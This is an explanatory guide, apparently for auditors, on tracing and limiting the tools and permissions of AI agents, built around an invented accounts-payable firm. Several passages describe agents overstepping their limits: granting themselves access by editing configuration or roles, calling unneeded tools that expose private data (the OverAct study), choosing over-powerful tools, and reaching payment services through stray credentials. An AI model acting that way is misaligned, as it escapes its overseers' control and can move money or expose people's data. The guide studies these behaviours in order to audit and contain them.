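A single approval can admit more tools than the approver realised. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* mentions Composio, whose more than 100 managed servers offer hundreds of tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes an experimental environment with over 18,000 tools made from the programming interfaces of existing services. Agents searched for tools as they worked, and GPT-5 did almost as well this way as when the researchers gave it the right tools. The auditor of such an agent needs the catalogue the agent can search as well as the few tools it loaded.

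One tool can also allow many operations. A database tool that accepts any query may be able to read one supplier's address or overwrite every supplier's bank details, depending on the credential it uses. The auditor should read the code of the accounts-payable agent's "read vendor record" tool and the permissions of its credential to check that the tool can't write.

Shells, which run typed commands, and web browsers are the tools whose capabilities depend most on their surroundings. An agent with a shell and a readable copy of the payment credential could call the payment service directly, even if nobody had given it the "release payment" tool. For such tools, the register should list the machine they run on, the files and credentials within reach, and the network addresses they can contact.

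### The study of 177,436 public tools

Surapani and colleagues take their count of agent tools from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Stein searched GitHub, where developers publish code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and unpopular entries, and used a language model to discard documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

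The same model then sorted the tools into three groups: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. To check the model's labels, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. By these definitions, four of the accounts-payable agent's eight tools are action tools, because even a draft payment changes the payment system.

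Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of that growth came from general-purpose tools that can operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Download counts are a rough guide to how much tools are used. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and an agent may never call a tool that has been installed. The calculation also treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. The data leave out private tools, which probably include those of a firm like the one in the example. Stein suggests that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

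The study supports checking the action and general-purpose tools first, though it doesn't show what any particular firm has installed. Stein argues that general-purpose tools are harder to govern because the same permission lets a browser download a necessary file or malware. New tools may also appear faster than a yearly inventory can track them. Stein detected help from AI coding agents in 62% of the servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

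### Reconciling 14 entries with 19 identities

The invented firm's register lists 14 agents. Its login records for January to June show 19 agent identities, and 13 of these, including the accounts-payable agent's, match entries in the register. Suppose the auditor has confirmed that each of the other six identities belongs to a separate agent.

| Group | Calculation | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| In the register and the login records | | 13 |
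| In the login records only (unregistered) | 19 − 13 | 6 |
| In the register only (inactive) | 14 − 13 | 1 |
| All known agents | 13 + 6 + 1 | 20 |

The register covers 14 of the 20 known agents, or 70%. If the auditor tested all 14 and found nothing wrong, the failure rate among known agents could still be anywhere from 0 to 30%, because the other 6 were not tested.

The inactive entry needs an explanation too. The agent may have been retired, in which case the auditor checks whether its credentials still work. It may also be running on an employee's login, so the records would not identify it separately. Bills and call records can help the auditor tell which is the case.

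A statistical method that biologists use to count wildlife can estimate the total number of agents, including any on neither list. It multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of agents on both. Here 14 × 19 ÷ 13 gives about 20.5, which suggests that the two lists together are almost complete. The estimate is reliable only if being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other, which is doubtful here. A team that registers its agent is also more likely to give it its own identity, while an agent that someone built informally may be on neither list. The true number is therefore probably higher.

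Auditors are most likely to miss agents that use an employee's login, because the records show them as that employee. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from customers of the security company Nudge Security. Agents that staff built inside sales, project and automation products often ran with their creator's access. These agents run on the product vendors' systems, so software on the firm's laptops doesn't detect them, and data passing directly between two cloud services never crosses the firm's network. More than half of the organisations with agents had them on at least two platforms, and each platform can have its own administration console to search.

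Surveys also suggest that unregistered tools are common, though the figures are rough. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 33% of the more than 380 security and technology professionals in a Salt Labs survey had found an unauthorised, shadow or misconfigured MCP server in the past year. Salt sells security products, and the question grouped misconfigured servers with unapproved ones, so the share who found an unapproved server may be lower.

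The auditor should report 20 known agents, list the records they searched, and show how many agents each record added. If the bills and gateway logs add no agents, the count becomes more convincing for agents that use a paid model or connect to a model from the firm's network. An agent that a sales manager built inside the customer database could still be missing, and the auditor would have to look for it in that product's settings.

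## Establishing who granted each capability and when

The register shows that the accounts-payable agent has eight tools, but an agent can acquire a tool without anyone deciding that it should. For each tool, the auditor looks for the grant, who made it and when. Where to look depends on how the agent got the tool.

### Six routes to a capability

| Route | Record it usually leaves | Whom the record names | What is often missing |
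|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's setting | Change log of the service or agent platform | The administrator's account | Who asked for the change |
| Code change | Commit, review and deployment records | The author, the reviewer and often a build service | Whether the reviewer could approve access to money |
| User's consent screen | Consent and token records in the login system | The user and the application | Whether the user was entitled to share that access |
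| Borrowed user login | Ordinary sign-in records | The user | The agent, and any sign of a grant |
| Shared service account | Record of the account's creation and permissions | The account, and perhaps its creator | Which person or agent used it |
| Parent agent | A hand-off in the harness's log, or a token exchange | The parent agent, the original user or both | Any human decision about the hand-off |

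Many capabilities need two of these routes. To let the agent release payments, a developer adds the tool to the harness, and an administrator gives the agent's credential permission to release money in the payment service. The agent needs both changes, so the capability starts on the date of the later one, and the auditor needs to find approval for both. The auditor can check the start date against the payment service's log, because the capability can't have started after the first successful call.

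The names need checking too. Git, the version-control software most developers use, lets people enter any author name. The code host's record of which account merged a change is better evidence. A build service often deploys the change, and its account name doesn't show who started the build.

Some agent products show their own "allow this tool?" button, separate from the login system's consent screen. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that a click on such a button is not authorisation by itself. They would require the product to tie the click to a grant that the login system issues and others can verify. Their text is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, so an auditor can use its argument but can't cite it as a binding rule.

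### What one token shows

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework that lets an application use a service on someone's behalf without knowing that person's password. The agent sends the user to an authorisation server, which is usually part of the firm's login system. The user signs in and approves the access. The server then issues an access token, which the agent presents to the payment service with each request.

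Many access tokens are short signed documents made up of fields called claims. A simplified token for the accounts-payable agent might contain these:

| Claim | Value | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | firm-login | Which authorisation server issued the token |
| sub (subject) | clerk-17 | The user for whom the agent is acting |
| client_id | ap-agent | The agent |
| aud (audience) | payment-service | The service that should accept the token |
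| scope | payments.draft payments.release | The operations allowed |
| iat (issued at) | 1778749200 | 14 May 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| exp (expires) | 1778751000 | 14 May 2026, 09:30 UTC |

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970. Kasselman and colleagues use the same two claims to separate the agent from the user. When an agent acts on its own behalf, it is usually also the subject, and the token contains no person's name.

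An access token's issue time can be later than the date of the grant, because an application may also hold a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens while the user is away. The clerk could have approved the access in January, and the agent could have collected a new half-hour token every working day since. The auditor needs the authorisation server's consent record to date the grant.

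The scope claim covers less than the scope of a grant. It lists permission names, and this one does not mention the $5,000 limit, a vendor or an invoice. The token shows only that the server accepted clerk-17's approval, not whether the clerk was entitled to let an agent release money.

By July the tokens from the audit period have expired, and a well-run firm won't have kept copies. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log a token's identifier or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token), because anyone who finds a complete live token in a log might be able to use it. The auditor then matches the identifier in the payment log with the authorisation server's issuing record. If the firm has deleted the issuing records, the auditor has nothing to match the identifier against. Static API keys are even less useful to the auditor because they contain none of these claims.

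### Passing authority along a chain

If the accounts-payable agent hands the release of a payment to a second agent, the second agent needs a token that the payment service will accept, and the auditor wants to be able to trace that token back to the clerk. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the standard way to exchange one token for another.

The application sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person on whose behalf it makes the request. It can add an actor token, which identifies whoever will do the work. If it sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation, and the payment service can't distinguish the agent from the clerk. When it sends both, the server can issue a delegation token that keeps the clerk as the subject and adds an "act" claim identifying the agent.

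Nested actor claims can record a longer chain. For the hand-off above, the subject would be clerk-17. The actor claim would identify the second agent as the current actor and contain a nested claim identifying the accounts-payable agent as the earlier actor. The "may_act" claim can identify in advance who is allowed to act for the subject.

Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors in a nested chain "informational only" and forbid services to use them in access decisions, even though the chain looks like the delegation record an auditor wants. A payment service that follows the standard would therefore accept a token whose chain included an agent the firm had banned, provided the subject and the current actor were acceptable. The authorisation server also decides whether the token identifies both the subject and the current actor.

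Later drafts describe further gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain through several exchanges, and they propose six ways to do so. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that there is no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. A token that lists no earlier actor is therefore weak evidence that no other agent was involved. The auditor should ask for the authorisation server's records of each exchange and rebuild the chain from them.

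Plain OAuth scopes also can't express permission for one particular payment. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, addresses this with a parameter called authorization_details, which holds structured data. They give the example of a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. For a $7,400 release, the accounts-payable firm could include the vendor, the invoice number and the amount. The authorisation server could show those details to the approver and put them in the token, which would link the approval to one payment.

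Each service still defines its own fields. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard provides no metadata describing these fields, so the firm and the payment service have to agree separately on what they mean. The auditor needs that agreement to interpret the token, and also needs to know whether the payment service checks the amount it pays against the amount in the token.

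### The Model Context Protocol after July 2026

MCP builds its authorisation rules on OAuth. Its revision of 28 July 2026 came too late to supply criteria for this audit, but most of the underlying ideas are older. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and finds no fundamentally new concept among them.

Several of the refinements make it clearer which authorisation server issued a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires client software to check that the issuer in an authorisation response, if one is included, matches the issuer it expected. The project's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also forbids clients from reusing their own credentials with a different authorisation server. These rules reduce the risk that an auditor will trace a grant to the wrong server.

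The rules also cover an agent that needs more access in the middle of a task. Suppose it holds a token to read vendor records and tries to change a bank account:

1. The MCP server should refuse the call and list the scopes it requires.
2. The client software adds those scopes to the ones it requested earlier.
3. It asks the authorisation server for a new token with the combined set. If the agent is acting for a user, the user may see a consent screen.
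4. If the server agrees, the client tries the call again.

The second token is a new grant and needs its own approver and date. The server's list in step 1 shows which permissions the call requires, but it isn't evidence that the agent should have them. The combined set of permissions also grows with each request, and these steps don't remove any. An auditor who looks only at the first token of the day would miss the permission to change the bank account.

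When an agent acts on its own behalf, there may be no user to see a consent screen. If a call needs extra scopes, the agent's client software may request them or abandon the call. If the authorisation server grants the scopes under a stored policy, the auditor has to find out who wrote and approved that policy.

MCP does not cover large parts of a delegation chain. Authorisation is optional, and the OAuth rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP. Servers that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the client take their credentials from the surrounding system, so auditors have no consent record from an MCP sign-in to inspect.

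MCP's authorisation rules also cover only the connection between the client and the MCP server. The server must reject tokens issued for other services and must not pass on the client's token. This reduces the confused deputy problem, but the server then needs a separate credential for the payment system behind it. If that credential belongs to a shared account, the payment system's log records the account's name, not the clerk's. Token exchange could carry the clerk's identity across, but the firm has to set it up. The protocol also leaves it to whoever runs the authorisation server to decide how it works internally, and its authorisation text doesn't define a role for a parent agent that hands work to another agent.

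### Delegation that the user signs

A proposal from early 2025 tries to put the person, the agent and the permission into one verifiable package. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the sign-in system built on it, with three tokens:

- A user ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
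- A delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how a service can check for withdrawal.

A service can then verify all three before it acts. The signature is the most useful part for an auditor because it ties the permission to a person more firmly than an administrator's note that the person agreed. But the signature can't show that the person had the power to agree. A clerk who isn't allowed to release payments could sign a valid token that lets an agent release them, unless the firm's systems also check the clerk's permissions.

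The framework separates permission for tasks, such as drafting a report, from permission for resources, such as a database. South and colleagues would enforce the resource limits with structured rules and treat plain-language instructions as guidance. A language model could translate a user's instruction into rules for that user to approve, though they concede that people may miss subtle translation errors. An auditor would therefore want both the original instruction and the final rules.

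They also describe a project agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with a precise interpretation of its permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the project agent approves it. If the project agent approves it, the log contains an approval but no human decision about that step. A firm could reasonably allow this for reading two columns, but the auditor should look for a person's approval before a payment is released.

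South and colleagues give a design and some example uses but report no trial in a working firm. They acknowledge that repeated sign-ins could be a burden and that the company running the login system could track an agent's activity across services. For an audit of January to June, the framework is more useful as a description of good evidence than as a standard the firm should have met.

### Borrowed and separate identities

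An agent that uses a clerk's login is quick to set up because nobody has to approve a new account. It also gets all of the clerk's access, including access the task doesn't require. Payments by either are logged under the clerk's name, so the auditor can only try to tell them apart by network address or working speed, and a clerk running a script would leave similar traces.

If the agent has its own identity, the firm can give it fewer permissions than the clerk and block it without locking the clerk out. But if the agent serves twelve clerks under its own name, the payment log records that ap-agent released the money but not which clerk asked for it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore want audit records to contain the agent's identifier and, if there is one, the user or system it acts for, both of which a delegation token carries.

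Separate identities can also reveal when an agent has authority that its user lacks. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tools. They point out that the organisation may offer a tool that a particular user isn't entitled to use. If clerk-17 isn't allowed to release payments, the agent shouldn't release one on that clerk's instruction, even though the firm has approved the agent. A service can't check this if the request identifies only ap-agent.

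In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), only 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace agent actions to a human or system in all their environments. Another 46% could in some environments, 9% couldn't in any, and 16% were unsure. Strata, which paid for the survey and sells identity software, describes the 28% as able to trace actions to a human sponsor. The Alliance's wording also counts actions traced only to a system, so the share who can trace actions to a person may be lower.

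According to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026), 285 IT and security professionals took the survey online in September and October 2025, and Strata helped write the questionnaire. The figures are respondents' own estimates, and nobody tested whether the 28% could do what they claimed. Weak tracing is unsurprising given that 44% of organisations used or planned to use static API keys, and 43% usernames with passwords.

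In a separate survey funded by another security company, 68% of organisations said they couldn't clearly distinguish human from agent activity (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). An auditor should therefore ask early which identities the firm's agents use, because the answer determines how much the auditor can prove from the logs.

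### Testing a grant

The auditor asks the same five questions about every grant.

| Question | Good evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | A dated request that gives the tool and its purpose | Accepting a ticket that someone opened after the change |
| Who approved? | An entry made from the approver's own account | Accepting a name that somebody else typed |
| Did that person have the power to approve? | The list of approvers in force on that date | Using today's list, or judging by job title |
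| Who switched it on? | The change log of the harness or the service | Stopping at the name of a build service |
| Did approval come first? | Exact times from both systems | Comparing dates without times or time zones |

Misreading a time zone can make an approval appear to come before a tool went live when it actually came after. Suppose a manager in New York approves a tool at 4:30 p.m. in January, and a cloud service records that the tool went live at 20:45 the same day. The approval appears to have come about four hours earlier. But if the cloud service records times in UTC, the tool went live 45 minutes before the approval, because 4:30 p.m. in New York is 21:30 UTC.

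An approval also has to match the capability that was deployed. Permission for "vendor access" might mean permission to read a supplier's address or to change its bank account. If the request doesn't make this clear, the auditor can ask the approver what they understood at the time, but a later recollection is weaker evidence than a record written when the approval was given.

One person may properly fill several of these roles. A developer can ask for a tool and, after someone else approves it, switch it on. If the developer also approves it, nobody else has considered the request. Whether this breaks a rule depends on the firm's policy, but the auditor should report it if the tool moves money.

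If the search finds no approval, the auditor should list the places searched and report that they found none, since the firm may have lost the record. If a test requires a record, it still fails without one, even if a manager gives an assurance that "we all agreed". The auditor can use that assurance to look for other evidence, such as a meeting invitation or a message from that week.

### When an agent grants itself access

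An agent can widen its own access if its tools can change the firm's permission settings. An agent with a shell might edit the harness's configuration, and one that can merge code might add a tool to its own list. An agent that holds an administrator's credential can change its role directly. The access-request assistant that Vuppala tested tried to do this with a dashboard.

If an agent changes its own permissions under a separate identity, its name appears in the change log as the author. If it uses an administrator's login, the change looks like the administrator's decision. For every change to the agent's permissions, the auditor should therefore check whether the agent made tool calls at the same moment and whether it could use the account that made the change. If the administrator was on leave that day, the auditor has good reason to investigate further.

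An agent may carry out a change that a person has already approved, as a build service does. The grant passes if the person had the authority to approve it and the change stayed within the approval. If the agent made the decision itself, the grant is an exception, even if a manager would have agreed. A grant is also an exception if one agent approved another's request, unless a person with the authority to do so had approved that arrangement in advance.

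Code review is harder to judge. Suppose a coding agent writes a 600-line change, one line of which gives the accounts-payable agent a new tool, and a developer approves the whole change. The record contains a human approval, but the developer may not have noticed the tool. An approval whose description mentions the tool is much stronger evidence that the developer knowingly granted it than one headed "clean-up". The firm can avoid this doubt by keeping tool permissions in a separate file and letting only designated people approve changes to it.

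### The timeline for the eight tools

At the invented firm, the auditor compares the approval records with the dates on which each tool went live.

| Tools | Approved | Live | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox, read invoices, read purchase orders, read vendor record, draft payment, send email | 8 January | 10 January | Approval came two days earlier |
| Change vendor record | No request or approval found | 3 March | Unapproved for the remaining 120 days of the period |
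| Release payment | 27 April | 20 April | Approval came seven days late |

The first six tools pass the date check. The auditor still checks that the approver had authority to approve them on 8 January and looks for any call before 10 January. An earlier call would mean that date is wrong or the agent had another way to reach the tool.

To investigate the change vendor record tool, the auditor starts with the settings log. If the log attributes the 3 March change to an administrator's account, the auditor asks the administrator who wanted the change and checks whether anyone else, including the agent, could use the account. The firm's approved list contains all eight tools, but somebody could have added this one after it went live, and the entry doesn't show who decided to add it. The agreed criterion requires approval before first use, so the grant fails if the auditor finds a single call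 to the tool without prior approval.

The approval for the release payment tool is dated 27 April, but the agent had already used the tool to release 84 of the period's 1,200 payments, or 7%. The approval can cover payments from that day onwards, but it can't show that anyone had authorised the earlier 84 when the agent released them. A manager could later examine and accept those payments, but that would be a new decision with its own date, and the exception would stand.

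A late approval doesn't show whether the payments were correct, so the auditor should list all 84 payments and match each one to an invoice and a vendor's bank account. The approval also doesn't settle whether the payments legally bind the firm. South and colleagues describe apparent authority, a doctrine under which a firm can be responsible for acts that an outsider reasonably believes it authorised. They consider it uncertain how the doctrine applies to AI agents, so the auditor reports the missing approval and leaves the legal question to the lawyers.

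The auditor should also ask what the approver knew on 27 April. If the request described the tool as not yet in use, the approver may not have realised that the agent had already been moving money with it for a week. Since nobody had filed a request for the change vendor record tool, the approver may also not have known that the agent could already change the bank accounts it would be paying.

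## Judging whether the permissions are too broad

Every one of an agent's grants can have a proper approver and date and still give the agent far more power than its work needs. To measure the excess, the auditor compares four sets of operations:

- Required: what the agent's task needs.
- Approved: what someone with the authority to decide agreed to.
- Permitted: what the agent's credentials allow.
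- Used: what the agent did during the audit period.

The permitted set has to cover everything the agent can reach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every pairing of an operation with a resource on which the agent can carry it out, directly or through a credential or tool server. By that definition, releasing money from the supplier account and releasing it from the payroll account count separately, even if one tool does both.

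| Mismatch | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted but not approved | Someone configured more than the approver agreed to, or the firm lost the approval | Find out who made the setting |
| Approved but not required | The approver accepted too wide a request | Ask what task the approver had in mind |
| Permitted but not required | Excess that a confused agent or an attacker could use | Remove it, starting with the most harmful operations |
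| Used but not required | The agent strayed from its task, or the required set is incomplete | Examine every use |
| Required but not permitted | Work is failing, or staff have found a way around the limit | Look for a second credential |
| Used but not permitted | The list of permissions is wrong or out of date, or the agent has another credential | Repeat the search for credentials |

ISACA gives an example of an agent using access it doesn't need. A firm lets an agent draft replies to support tickets. To improve the replies, the agent also looks up customers' purchase histories and billing records. Its credentials allow these lookups, but nobody agreed to them.

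### Establishing what the task requires

Copying the used set is the quickest way to fill the required set, but it makes everything the agent did count as required, so the agent can never appear to have exceeded its task. It also leaves out rare work, such as year-end payments when the log covers only January to June.

It is better to start from the work itself:

1. Take the agent's purpose from the register and the firm's written procedure for paying suppliers.
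2. Follow an ordinary payment and each known variation, such as a credit note or a cancelled order, and write down every operation and what it acts on.
3. Ask the person responsible for the process to confirm the list before anyone looks at the usage log.
4. Compare the list with the log and decide each difference on its merits.

The last step may add an operation. For example, the agent may need to read a payment's status after a timeout so that it doesn't pay twice, and a procedure written for people might not mention this.

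If the firm is unsure whether an agent needs a permission, it can remove the permission in a test system and see whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (2026) applies this method to the rules that software projects give to coding agents. It runs the same task with and without a permission and flags the permission if both runs pass the tests. The method only detects needs that the tests cover, so a firm that never tests a credit note could remove an operation that credit notes need.

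Some tasks have more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. It found more than one such set for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of those on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office products. The sets for a given task always allowed different operations. Where there are several such sets, an auditor can't insist on one, but can ask why the firm chose a set that would do more damage if misused than another.

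A language model can draft the set of permissions a task requires, but a person needs to check it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes earlier tests in which leading models withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need.

### OverAct and the unreliability of usage logs

Agents often call tools that their task doesn't need, so a usage log tends to show more access than the task requires. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for access to private data. The researchers built 48 tools, six for each of eight fields such as banking, healthcare and staff records, and wrote 720 requests with precise, moderately specific or vague wording. For each request, they identified the smallest set of tools that could answer it, taking the user's words literally. Two people independently labelled the original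 240 requests and agreed closely, and the researchers produced the rest by rewording those.

They tested seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, with three runs of every request, and used three measures:

- The scope inflation ratio divides the number of tools the agent called by the number in the smallest set.
- The task completion rate is the share of the necessary tools that the agent called. It doesn't check whether the arguments were right or the task succeeded.
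- The privacy violation score adds up the categories of personal data that the unnecessary calls exposed.

All seven models called more tools than necessary on average, from 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times as many for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with a mean of 1.72. DeepSeek-v3 also missed a fifth of the necessary tools, so its low ratio doesn't show that it was better at avoiding unnecessary ones. The wording of the request had the largest effect. The models were nearly perfect on precise requests but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary on vague ones.

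Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between two errors, though they don't claim to have verified what happens inside the models. Suppose that missing a necessary tool is *r* times as bad as calling an unnecessary one. The best policy is then to call any tool whose chance of being necessary is above 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 4, the threshold is 20%, so the agent will call tools that are probably unnecessary.

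They also tried five additions to the prompt. The first row below gives the averages without any addition.

| Instruction in the prompt | Scope inflation ratio | Task completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| Use only the tools on this list, which is the exact smallest set | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Do only what the user explicitly asked | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 0.86 |
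| First state what the user is asking for | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 |

The last instruction would probably work better in real use, because the test left the agent's question unanswered and scored the request as incomplete.

Only the permission list reduced unnecessary tool calls without lowering task completion, and it worked only when it was exact. Adding spare tools to the list increased the unnecessary calls roughly in proportion. A firm that approves a few extra tools just in case should therefore expect its agent to use them. In this test, the list was only text in the prompt, and the harness did not enforce it.

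Asking only for justifications made the results worse. When four of the models had to justify each planned call before making it, their average ratio on the moderately specific and vague requests rose from 2.28 to 2.42, and their privacy violation score rose by 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models treated giving a reason as permission to make the call. Telling the models to remove unjustified calls, without writing out reasons, cut the privacy score by 36%. Doing both cut it by 43%, but the completion rate fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Even if a log gives a plausible reason for every call, an auditor still has to check whether the task needed each one.

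OverAct's literal standard is strict. When a user asked for an update on their finances, the smallest set of calls covered only the current account balance, though many people would expect more. People judged 340 of the excess calls and found 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For precise requests, the unwanted share was 93%.

OverAct included no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on a related choice between a powerful tool and a weaker one that was sufficient. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 broke least privilege in fewer than 10% of cases, but most of the models did so noticeably often. Models were much more likely to choose the powerful tool unnecessarily after the weaker one failed, so days with service outages are a good time to look for this behaviour.

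### Counting the excess

The accounts-payable auditor's agreed criterion allows the payment credential only to draft and release payments. The payment service divides this work into eight operations, such as creating, correcting and cancelling a draft. These operations are distinct from the agent's eight tools, since one tool can use several operations and some tools use other credentials.

| Set | Operations |
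|---|---|
| Required | 8 |
| Approved by 30 June | 8 |
| Permitted | 20 |
| Used | 9 |

The credential permits 12 operations that the task doesn't need, so 60% of the permissions are excess. The agent used one of the 12, changing a vendor record, and the auditor found no approval for that operation. The auditor should examine every use of it, starting with any that altered a bank account. If the auditor had taken the list of required operations from the usage log, they would have calculated the excess as 55% and wrongly counted changing vendor records as required.

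The percentage is a rough measure. It depends on how finely the payment service divides its operations, and it weights deleting a vendor the same as reading a payment's status. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting operations by what they can change, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Even without weights, the auditor can list the excess operations in order of the harm they could do.

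Systems are often given far more permissions than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub over-privileged. This pattern helps explain how the firm ended up with 12 unneeded operations, but it doesn't make them safe to keep.

### When the agent serves several people

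An agent that works for several clerks can let them exceed their own permissions. For example, it might release a payment for clerk-17, who is only allowed to draft payments. To prevent this, the agent's effective permissions should include only what both its own grant and the rights of the user it is serving allow. Under the same rule, an agent without access to salaries doesn't gain it by working for a payroll clerk who has it.

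To check this, the auditor needs the agent's grant and each clerk's rights on the date of the call. When the agent runs a scheduled job for no particular user, no user's rights limit the grant, so the grant itself has to be narrow.

The overlap between an agent's grant and its user's rights can still be too wide if other people see the result. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, gives an example in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). A chief financial officer (CFO) has an agent answer questions in a chat channel where some members may not read salary data. The CFO may read it, and the agent acts with the CFO's permission, so it can disclose salaries to the whole channel. An auditor who checked only the agent's grant and the CFO's rights would find nothing wrong. The agent can safely disclose only what its grant, the CFO's rights and the rights of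 everyone in the channel all allow, and according to the Foundation, agents have no standard method for keeping to that limit.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) recommends working out the overlap before the agent retrieves anything, so that the salaries never reach the model. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the argument is sound, because a filter applied afterwards can stop only what it recognises. Kolhe also points out that the calculation needs accurate permissions for everyone in the channel. Someone who joins later may be able to read the old messages, so a firm with sensitive data may prefer the agent to answer the CFO privately.

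The accounts-payable agent's audience includes people outside the firm. A supplier that asks about a late payment is allowed to see its own invoices but not a competitor's prices. The agent can read both, so the firm should let it load only the records of the supplier it is writing to.

### Limits inside a tool

A list of tool names can't express a rule like that. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose user signs in to GitHub with an older kind of token that grants broad access. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools in that repository. If the list were cut to those two tools, the assistant could still read all the user's other repositories.

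Surapani and colleagues therefore apply least privilege to a call's arguments and to the data it returns, as well as to the choice of tool. For the accounts-payable agent, this could mean the following limits.

| Tool | What the name alone allows | A narrower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send email | Any message to anyone | Recipients whose addresses are in the vendor record |
| Release payment | Any amount, to any vendor, from any account | The supplier account, an approved invoice, and no more than $5,000 without a person's approval |
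| Read inbox | All mail in the mailbox | The invoices folder |
| Read vendor record | Every kind of record for every vendor | Payment details of the vendor on the current invoice |

Each limit needs upkeep because it can block legitimate work. A new supplier may write from an address that isn't in the vendor record yet, or someone may file an invoice in the wrong folder. If the limits wrongly refused 0.5% of the agent's 220 daily calls, somebody would have to sort out about one refusal a day. Surapani and colleagues want to judge least-privilege systems by their wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop.

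Too much friction in granting permissions can reduce a firm's control over its agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many people stop reading them. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad administrator role to get a pilot working and never narrow it afterwards.

Operations that are hard to reverse, such as releasing money and sending email, should have the most detailed limits. Reading purchase orders can have a simpler rule. Limits are easier to maintain if they use records the firm already keeps, such as the vendor list. But a limit that only allows email to addresses on the vendor list gives no protection if the agent can edit that list, because an attacker could first get the agent to add a new address.

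Software might eventually take over some of this work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that computing a separate set of permissions for each task when the agent receives it is feasible. Parkinson and colleagues propose a small permanent set with temporary additions that expire automatically, but only as a concept, and they leave open how well it would work. With either design, the auditor would have to examine the rules that produce the permissions, because no single list would cover the whole period.

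### Operations that are dangerous together

The accounts-payable agent can change a vendor's bank details and then pay that vendor. Under separation of duties, this is a finding even if the agent has never done both together. The fix is easy because the agent doesn't need to change vendor records to make payments. The firm can remove permission to change those records from the agent's credential and leave such changes to a person who can't release payments.

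Removing unneeded operations also leaves fewer combinations to review. Going from twenty operations to the eight required ones cuts the number of pairs from 190 to 28. One of those pairs still deserves attention because it lets the agent both draft and release the same payment. A firm might accept this for small amounts if software independently matches each payment to an invoice and a purchase order.

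Some dangerous combinations involve information as well as money. Parkinson and colleagues propose a ceiling that no agent may cross, based on an existing guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. It forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending information out or changing a system. Each access uses up part of the agent's budget, and uses more as the agent approaches the ceiling. The amount is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the agent has already held in its current session. With one of the three elements the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system blocks the third. An element keeps counting after the access ends, because the model may still have the data in its context.

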